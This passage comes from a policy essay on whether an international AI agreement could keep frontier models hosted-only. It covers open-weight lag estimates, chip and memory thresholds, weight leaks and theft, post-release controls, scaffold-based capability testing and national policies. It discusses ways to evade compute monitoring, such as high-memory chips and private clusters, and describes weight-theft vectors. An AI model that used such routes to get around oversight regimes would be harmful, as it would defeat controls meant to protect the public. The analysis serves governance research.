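The right-hand side is the least a builder can be left with, because she can still reach it after a ban. No log, cap or ban can take away more than the difference between the two sides.

The invented example below shows the percentage of a set of research tasks that each system completes before and after one company publishes a better open-weight model.

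| System | Before the release | After the release |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, no scaffold | 50 | 50 |
| Hosted model, best scaffold | 80 | 80 |
| Best free model, no scaffold | 35 | 45 |
| Best free model, best scaffold | 60 | 72 |
| Most that hosting can deny | 20 | 8 |

The hosted model's scaffold gain is 30 points, but even before the release, a banned builder could lose only 20. The release reduces that to 8 points for banned customers, people in countries the provider does not serve, and people who never applied for an account.

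The floor also limits how strict a provider can be. If its restrictions held customers to 65 points with the hosted model, they would do better with the free one, which reaches 72. Honest customers would leave along with the others, and the provider could no longer log their work.

Nobody can lower the floor of freely available capability, but it can rise without another release. A better scaffold for an old released model raises it, and so does cheaper training. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls the result of cheaper training an "access effect": as algorithms and chips improve, more people can afford to train a model to a given standard. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a fixed accuracy about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. After about six and a half years at that rate,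 a model that took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train would need fewer than 10²², the level at which monitoring begins in MIRI's draft agreement. Language models may progress at a different rate, and the draft would ban much of the research that produces these efficiency gains.

### Hardware for the models already in circulation

Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10²⁴. Both exceed the draft's limit of 10²⁴, and both have been public since 2025. In the data behind a comparison by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and a large version of Qwen3 fall between 4.2 and 5.8 × 10²⁴, and anyone can download all four.

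The draft's monitoring limit is the computing capacity of 16 H100 chips. Whether a model can run on a cluster below that limit depends mainly on memory, because the chips have to hold the model's weights. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory. The table gives the approximate memory needed for the weights alone, and a working system needs some more.

| Model | Size of the weights | H100 chips | Within the 16-chip limit? |
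|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 60 GB | 1 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1, compressed to 4 bits per weight | 350 GB | 5 to 8 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1, as published | 690 GB | 9, or 16 in standard servers of eight | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, compressed to 4 bits per weight | 1,400 GB | At least 18 | No |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in December 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Without compression, they would take up 5.6 terabytes.

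The last row protects the regime less than it seems to. Nvidia's H200 chip does about as many operations per second as the H100 but has 141 GB of memory. Twelve could hold the compressed Kimi model and would count as only 12 chips under a rule based on computing capacity. The drafters could close this gap by also limiting memory, but to catch gpt-oss-120b they would have to monitor single chips.

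A private cluster of this size is also fast enough for scaffold development. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, so 16 H100s running it would process about 930 million tokens a day if they achieved only 5% of their theoretical speed. The 60-design search from the rate-limit example, which needs 6 billion tokens, would then take about a week, compared with 600 days on one capped account.

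Renting access to a hosted model is even easier, for anyone willing to let the hosting company log their use. In AISI's tests, a hacking exercise of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. If the scaffold search used a similar mix of tokens, it would cost about $71 on the DeepSeek model.

R1 and gpt-oss-120b now trail the best open-weight models. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the May 2025 version of R1 scores 142 and gpt-oss-120b scores 141, while Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 152. Under the draft agreement, a company could train a new model with up to 10²⁴ operations and offer it only as a hosted service. If that model were weaker than the best open-weight model, hosting it would restrain nobody. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms and data to make models of that size considerably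 more capable by the time an agreement takes effect, so a new one might surpass R1, but it would have more trouble surpassing the open-weight models of late 2026.

### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

The latest estimate is that open-weight models are about three months behind hosted ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared them on 3 December 2026, using an index that puts old and new models on a common scale. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. The first publicly available hosted model to reach that score was Claude Fable 5.1, 93 days earlier. Fable 5.2, the leading hosted model, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

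The gap had been only 64 days when Moonshot put the Kimi weights on the download site Hugging Face in early November, a release covered by TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). It has grown by a day each day since and will keep growing until somebody releases a better open-weight model, so any figure depends partly on how recent the last release was.

Most other estimates are longer. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, counting an open-weight model as having caught up when the hosted model was not clearly better. The lag was six months when the open-weight model had to have the higher score. Epoch AI thinks even this may understate the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with secret questions and the leading companies do not release all their best models.

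The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also reports longer lags. It judged GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released six months earlier. An earlier CAISI evaluation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

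For cyberattacks, AISI measured a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten in 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. A model that far behind can still do damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each.

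The lag varies widely around its average from task to task, and the condition for hosted access has to hold for each task separately. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, close to Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. On ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild entire programs, it scored 31.5% against 65.0% for a commercial model, according to the Korean forum post *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026). Keeping the best models hosted would deny a builder very little in command-line work but a great deal in rebuilding programs.

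None of these studies measures the condition directly, because none included a search for the best possible scaffold on both sides. The real margin could be smaller than the published gap, since studies in the opening section found larger scaffold gains for weaker models, but it could be larger if Epoch AI is right about secret tests.

The gap can also change faster than a treaty could. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American officials and companies had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July. The new model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of web-page coding, and Moonshot published the weights later that month. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly weaker than the newest hosted models at cyber tasks.

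At present, open-weight developers catch up with each hosted model within months, so hosting only delays access to its abilities. If a freeze stopped everyone from training larger models, the hosted models would keep whatever lead they had on that day, apart from what people gained with scaffolds and small amounts of fine-tuning. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an idea of the size of that lead. With a lag of 4.4 months, hosted models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. Premise 6 could therefore hold under a freeze, but only for the abilities that the strongest hosted models have beyond open-weight ones, and only while nobody published or stole their weights.

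### Leaks

A leak usually harms a hosting regime more than a deliberate release does, because companies often release models weaker than the best hosted ones, while a thief would prefer the strongest. If the stolen model became freely available, the margin between hosted and freely available models would disappear for everyone who could run it. If the thief kept it secret, the regime would still rely on that margin, even though it no longer existed for the thief.

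The best-known public leak was of Meta's LLaMA models. Meta announced them in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but users kept passing the files directly to one another. By mid-March, programmers had the smaller versions running on laptops. Meta had vetted the recipients, but it could not control what they did with the files once they had them.

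Business customers can leak weights too. In January 2024 a model called "miqu" appeared online, and the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a version of an older Mistral model. Sealed local copies would make such a leak much harder.

Neither leak matters much today, because later open-weight models are far better. A stolen model normally loses its advantage within months. Under a freeze, a stolen model would stay among the best in the world until the freeze ended, so thieves would have more reason to steal one and governments would have more reason to protect them.

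*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, describes 38 ways to attack a company's weights, including bribing employees and tampering with hardware. It defines five levels of security, the lowest meant to stop amateurs and the highest meant to stop priority operations by the most capable states. It concludes that protection against those states would need much more investment over several years. It also recommends that companies keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access to them, and restrict the software through which anyone can use them.

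Two incidents in autumn 2026 show how close intruders can get to a company's secrets without obtaining its weights. In October the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (2026). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, and the engineer has pleaded not guilty. The same month, eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (2026) reported that researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. Cathedral said the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer details but no weights, and said Cathedral had overstated the risk.

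This is mildly reassuring. Weights can be better protected than salary records, and their size helps, since copying 1.4 terabytes over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 31 hours. A company can make copying slower and easier to notice by limiting outgoing traffic from the machines that hold its weights. But a lack of evidence that anyone took the weights doesn't prove that nobody did, particularly if the thief were a state that intended to keep the copy for itself.

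### Ten holders and a 2% chance

Even good security could fail over the life of a long agreement. Suppose n organisations each hold a copy of the best permitted model, and each has a probability p of leaking it in any given year. If the leaks are independent of one another, the chance of no leak in T years is

(1 − p)ⁿᵀ

If ten holders each have a 2% yearly risk of a leak, the chance of five years without one is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. All these numbers are invented. The table shows how this chance changes with the number of holders and the length of the agreement, with the yearly risk kept at 2%.

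| Holders | No leak in 5 years | No leak in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 67% |
| 3 | 74% | 30% |
| 10 | 36% | 2% |

The last column matters because Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades. For ten holders to have a 90% chance of avoiding any leak for just five years, each would have to cut its yearly risk to about 0.2%.

The holders' risks are probably not independent. Holders may buy the same chips, use the same software and face the same foreign intelligence service, so a single flaw could expose several of them at once. In the extreme case, where they all leak together or not at all, ten holders would be no riskier than one, and the chance of five years without a leak would be 90%. For these invented risks, the chance probably lies between that and the 36% that independence would give. One leak can also make later ones more likely, because a thief who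 succeeds against one holder learns how to attack the next.

The calculation supports RAND's advice to keep fewer copies. It also shows a drawback of some arrangements that would make the regime more trustworthy. If each member state held its own copy, or inspectors could reach the machines that store the weights, the weights could leak from more places and through more people.

### Controls that remain after release

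Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, but it does not end all control over the model. Pilz and colleagues overstate the loss when they write that release causes "irreversible proliferation, foregoing any control". Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication, "but only at the right chokepoints". A government could still act at large computing facilities, at download sites and on later versions of a model.

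Current American rules provide little basis for controlling released weights. A rule from January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the law firm Perkins Coie explains that the rule did not control open-weight models. According to Tech Policy Press, the government was not enforcing the licence requirement in mid-2026, and once weights were public, nobody could practically contain their spread worldwide.

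Large computing facilities are the most promising of the three. Kimi K3.1 Pro does not fit on 16 H100s, so many users will rent it from a hosting company. Demand could be high, because *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that produced Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. The regime could license these hosts, make them keep usage logs, apply the same rate limits as for any other hosted model, and stop them from serving a particular model. These measures would affect ordinary businesses and the scaffolds that need the most computation.

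A builder with something to hide would avoid such a host. She could spend up to $500,000 on a private cluster, or use a smaller model on one chip. Large facilities also become less necessary as small models improve. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year. A freeze might slow this, but it would not affect the small models already in circulation.

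Download sites can make a model harder to find. If Hugging Face removed one, many casual users would give up, and companies would hesitate to build products on files with a doubtful legal status. A September 2026 Lawfare essay reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called sanctions "on the table" in the dispute over Chinese open-weight models. Sanctions could push large American sites to remove such models, but they would not reach copies that people had already downloaded, just as Meta's takedown requests did not stop the LLaMA files from circulating. A site's records may show which account downloaded a model, but not what software the user later builds around it.

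Governments and developers can also influence later versions. When Moonshot prepared Kimi K3.1 Pro for release, it removed cybersecurity material from some of the training data, and the model's score on the company's own test of writing exploits fell from 90.5% to 81.0%. By then the weights of Kimi K3 had been public for about three months, so anyone who preferred the older model could keep it. Users can also train a missing skill back in if they have suitable data and some expertise.

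The regime would do better to stop stronger versions from appearing. The draft's limits on training already help do this, and a ban on publishing new weights would help further. The ban would keep new releases from increasing the capability available to everyone, but the regime still would not know what people were building on the models they already had. To find a scaffold on a private machine, investigators would need a tip, a search warrant, or some trace of what the scaffold had done in the outside world.

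## The case for releasing weights, and where policy stands

A ban on publishing new weights would also affect hospitals, universities and small companies that have never tried to build a prohibited scaffold. The best-supported defence of open weights is an industry letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published with the names of more than 270 companies and organisations. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they still oppose a prohibition. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the effects of open models are often hard to quantify, so people tend to focus on whichever benefits or risks they already care about most.

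### Control over data and access

A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines does not have to send patient records to an AI company. A court could still demand the hospital's logs, but the hospital decides what to log. A lawsuit against a provider does not expose the hospital's records, whereas the 2025 preservation order exposed those of ChatGPT users. The signatories add that organisations can keep the expertise they build into a model without becoming locked into one provider.

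Zero data retention and sealed hardware can give hosted customers some of the same protection, but only if the provider keeps its promises and the chips have no serious flaws. A local model is still safer for the most sensitive records. This advantage shrinks for the largest models, which most hospitals would have to rent from a hosting company.

A second argument is that people can use open weights without anyone's continuing permission. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander calls open weights the only way an AI can truly be its user's property. If AI becomes central to the economy, he suggests, open weights could separate "free yeomen" from "corporate serfs". The shutdown of Fable 5 on 12 June gave foreign customers a practical reason to agree. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 came out the next day, according to R Street's *Model Panic*,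 and no government could have switched off downloaded copies.

Governments speak of digital sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to run essential technology without another country's permission. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* discusses a "third stack" of open models and varied hardware, which middle powers could use instead of American or Chinese systems. This stack would be viable only if those countries agreed on standards and pooled their purchasing.

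Free weights can also create dependence. An essay in Lawfare compares them to the subsidised equipment that Chinese companies used to build telephone networks abroad. Ethiopia came to depend on one such network, and needed years and a second Chinese supplier to recover some bargaining power over it.

The comparison fits chips and technical support better than it fits the weights. A downloaded model keeps running if its developer stops cooperating, but the user gets no newer versions. Under a freeze on training, few newer versions would exist. A country with a good model on its own machines could rely on it for years, so a treaty would make private copies more valuable and governments more reluctant to do without them.

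### Inspection, prices and power

Outside researchers who have a model's weights can measure what happens inside it, retrain it, and repeat an experiment on an unchanged copy. A hosted model may not allow such repetition, because the provider can alter or retire it between experiments. The signatories argue that closed models may fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that a broad community of testers will find and repair more weaknesses.

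In a statement on 27 July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with much of the letter but not with this part. He doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while the defence would take years.

Finding a weakness in an open-weight model also does not fix the copies people have already downloaded. In August, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued against Chinese open-weight models, citing government tests in which one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams (CNAS, 2026). DeepSeek could fix its next version, but not the one already in circulation. Researchers could instead study the weights at a provider's site, which would preserve much of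 the scientific benefit of release, as long as the regime, not the provider, chose the researchers.

Open weights also lower prices, because several companies can host the same model and compete on price. R Street, which opposes restrictions, says GLM-5.2 performs within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the cost. CAISI found that the same model was about six months behind, which suggests that the one-point gap depends on the choice of tests. AISI's comparison of DeepSeek and Claude prices makes the price advantage more believable. The regime could create similar competition by licensing a permitted model to several secure hosts, but each additional host would increase the risk of a leak.

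The concern about power is harder to answer. Under a hosted-only rule, a few companies and the governments that regulate them would decide who may use the best models, and for what. Courts and appeal bodies could correct some bad decisions, but someone who owns a copy of a model can use it without having to appeal.

### The marginal-risk test

Defenders of release also dispute how much harm it adds. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk beyond what closed models, search engines and other existing tools already create. An analyst identifies a threat, establishes the existing risk and defences, and looks for evidence that open models add to that risk. The analyst then considers how easily society could defend against any added risk, and states any assumptions. When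 Kapoor and colleagues applied this framework to studies of misuse, they found too little research to say how much risk open models added.

The test helps expose weak arguments for restriction. A model that explains a laboratory procedure adds little risk if a web search finds the same instructions. Anthropic used similar reasoning against the June shutdown when it showed that other models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5.

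It works less well when regulators apply it to one release after another, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. In the invented example from the previous section, a release raised the share of a set of research tasks that the best free system could do from 60% to 72%. A regulator who blocked that release but allowed a 3-point increase each time would still reach 72% after four releases. The regime could avoid this by fixing the baseline on one date, such as the first day of a freeze.

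The comparison must also include hardware requirements. A new model that matched Kimi K3.1 Pro but ran on a single chip would give many more people access to that level of capability, even though it would not raise the highest level freely available.

The attacks that GLM-5.3 built from Firefox security fixes suggest that the 2024 finding is also becoming outdated. These attacks alone do not prove that releasing weights carries a high marginal risk, since hosted models may be able to do the same work. But providers of hosted models can watch for such work and close accounts.

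### A capability limit on release

The regime could permit some releases and forbid others. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers in which a model's openness depends on risk assessment and demonstrated safety. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* recommends the same principle for Europe. It also recommends that the EU direct part of its roughly €2 trillion in yearly public procurement to European open-weight developers.

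For the regime, the limit would have to cover scaffolds. With P(m, s) defined as in the previous section, let L be the highest performance on a dangerous task that the regime will accept. A developer may release m only if

(highest P(m, s) over all s) ≤ L

The limit would leave some of the arguments for release nearly intact and weaken others.

| Benefit of release | What remains under the limit | A partial substitute for stronger models |
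|---|---|---|
| Data stays with the user | Most of it, for work that a weaker model can do | Sealed copies on the customer's site |
| Nobody can cut off access | All of it for released models | Guaranteed access under the treaty, with hosts in several countries |
| Outsiders can inspect the model | Much of it, though findings may not apply to stronger models | Supervised research at the provider's site |
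| Lower prices | Most of it for routine tasks | Several licensed hosts |
| Less concentrated power | Little, because the strongest models stay with a few hosts | Appeals and joint inspection |

The marginal-risk argument could help set the limit, L. If L were the level that open-weight models had already reached with their best scaffolds, a new release could not raise the level of ability already available, though it might make the same ability available on cheaper hardware. Open-weight models are about three months behind hosted ones, so this limit would currently allow very capable releases.

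### Testing for scaffolds nobody has built

A regulator can test a model only with scaffolds that exist, but it can try to anticipate others by giving the model more help than any current scaffold does. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind had experts choose the best of several possible next steps when an agent got stuck. They counted each choice among N options as log₂ N bits of help, so a choice among eight counts as three bits. If a model needs only a few bits to finish a dangerous task, a somewhat better scaffold might soon supply them.

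Repeated attempts provide another warning. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 2% of the time has about an 87% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 100 tries. A scaffold that could recognise the correct answer would make a nearly useless model fairly reliable. This calculation does not cover scaffolds that split a task into easier parts, which could raise the success rate on each try.

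The regulator should also fine-tune the model, since anyone who downloads it can. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology, with web browsing, and in hacking, with a coding environment. The fine-tuned model still performed worse than OpenAI's hosted model o3. It may have added slightly to what people could already do in biology with other open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. This is the closest precedent for the regime's test, but OpenAI was testing its own product, with the tools available in 2025.

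Whatever methods it used, the regulator would need a safety margin for techniques invented after a model's release. It could estimate one by running older models with today's scaffolds and measuring how far their scores now exceed their best at release. If it did this for 19 models, it could take the largest gain as the margin. If later models' gains came from the same distribution, the next model would have a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the margin, and the chance that at least one of the next 20 would exceed it is 20/39, or about 51%. A new kind of scaffold could raise both chances.

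Large margins would rule out many useful models. StarHarness raised GPT-5.5's score on one benchmark by 27.9 points. With a margin of that size and a limit of 60%, a model could score no more than about 32% in the regulator's tests. That margin is probably too strict, because the gain was measured against an ordinary scaffold rather than the best one available.

Hosting a model before releasing its weights would give the regulator better evidence. Outsiders could compete for a year to build the best scaffold for it, with prizes for large gains, and the regulator could run automated searches on the same tasks. The regulator would then release the model only if the best result, plus a margin, stayed below L. This would considerably reduce the uncertainty for the first few years after release. If a freeze lasted for decades, nobody could estimate the margin with much confidence, so a cautious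 regulator would release only models well below L.

### The American debate

American policy has never prohibited publishing weights. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president, recommended against restricting open weights at that time. It wanted the government to collect evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

Since then, rivalry with China has driven most of the pressure for restrictions. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese labs to its trade blacklist, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Talk of sanctions after the launch of Kimi K3 prompted the industry letter. Masnick (2026) writes on the blog Techdirt that Nvidia put the letter together, and that OpenAI and Google signed it only after people noticed their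 absence. Nvidia sells chips, so it has a commercial reason to favour models that customers run on their own hardware.

Anthropic did not sign, but Amodei said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be running legitimate businesses. He wants tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. In his headline, Masnick accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. The accusation has some merit if no open-weight model could pass the tests, but that depends on the pass mark, which Amodei did not specify.

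In November the Republican chairs of two House committees called the growing use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also recommended building up American open models, which many opponents of restrictions want too. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* calls policies that impede American open-weight developers the greatest single threat to the country's lead. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the government to make safer open-weight models a national priority. Most of this debate is therefore about whose weights Americans should use, and a hosted-only rule would conflict with both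 sides' goal of building up American open models.

### What a ban would involve, and whether weights are speech

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Much depends on which act the law forbids. Bans on business use or on download sites would leave private copies running. A ban on publication would help the regime most, because only it would act before copies exist, but it would also be the most exposed to a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment.

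Courts have considered similar questions about software. In Bernstein v. United States (1999), a federal appeals panel treated encryption source code as speech and struck down a licensing rule for exporting it. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the court ruled again. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), another appeals court accepted that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order addressed what the program did.

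Weights are less like ordinary speech than source code is, because nobody reads billions of numbers to learn another person's ideas, as programmers do with code. But researchers do publish weights so that colleagues can study them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether weights are protected speech and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless.

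Such protections could conflict with the year of testing described above. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, go to court to block a film, and carry the burden of proof. If the same standard applied to weights, the regulator might have to allow a model's release before it could predict what scaffolds people would build around it. A court might allow more time for a serious danger, but no court has ruled on this.

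### European and Chinese rules

The EU's AI Act permits open weights and places lighter duties on many developers who release them. A developer that publishes the weights and basic information about a model under a free licence can skip some technical documentation. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of those models must test them, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

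That threshold is ten times the training limit in MIRI's draft agreement, so a new model trained within that limit would normally get the lighter treatment in Europe. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a dangerous model, but this would not undo the release of its weights. A rule allowing only hosted access would need new European legislation.

China's position is less settled than its many releases suggest. In a speech on 17 July, President Xi Jinping called open-source AI a "historic opportunity", according to the Atlantic Council. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi turned next to security and controllability, and closed with a warning about loss of control. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead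 to a clampdown, because the state already watches the domestic internet closely, but he thinks the risk of cyberattacks on Chinese interests might lead to one.

Nine days before the speech, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. CNAS (2026) notes that the options went as far as barring public release.

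In October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. It invited comments until 15 November and required companies to register certain transfers in the meantime (商务部, 2026). The controls could cover models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading abilities, according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026). Kimi K3 and the newer K3.1 Pro both have more than 2 trillion parameters.

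In 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said that installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines would normally count as a technology export, but serving the same customer through an API, an app or a website would not. The American order in June treated hosted use the opposite way.

The Chinese draft favours hosted access for private deals, but it contains a large exception. Companies that open-source a controlled technology would receive a licence automatically, almost as soon as they reported the export, and technology already in the public domain would be exempt. In CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Chilukuri sees the draft as a potential shift away from China's long-standing support for open-weight models. The draft's effect so far looks small, since Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early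 November, during the consultation. But officials could later start refusing the licences that the draft makes automatic.

### How much agreement a hosted-only rule needs

Limits on chips can help even if some countries refuse to join, because they leave less hardware for prohibited training. A ban on publishing weights would need every country whose companies can train a strong enough model, because a single release from outside the agreement could increase the capabilities available to everyone. At present that means at least the United States and China, and possibly France and a few others. If the members also controlled the supply of chips, fewer outsiders could train such a model, and an agreement between the United States and China would achieve most of the effect.

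The two governments have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and in September they set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Amodei thinks China might also accept safety tests before release, since it has its own reasons to fear biological weapons. None of this commits either side to keeping weights private. China has also promised easier technology exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which suggests wider sharing.

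A hosted-only rule would also burden the two countries differently. Webster notes that Chinese startups have too few chips to serve many users while they train their next models. Releasing weights lets foreign companies run the models on their own hardware, and still brings the developers attention and investment. Under a freeze, Chinese companies could move some chips from training to serving users, but probably not enough to serve customers around the world. To win China's consent to a hosted-only rule, the United States might have to sell it more chips for monitored data centres, and American export controls currently aim to prevent such sales.
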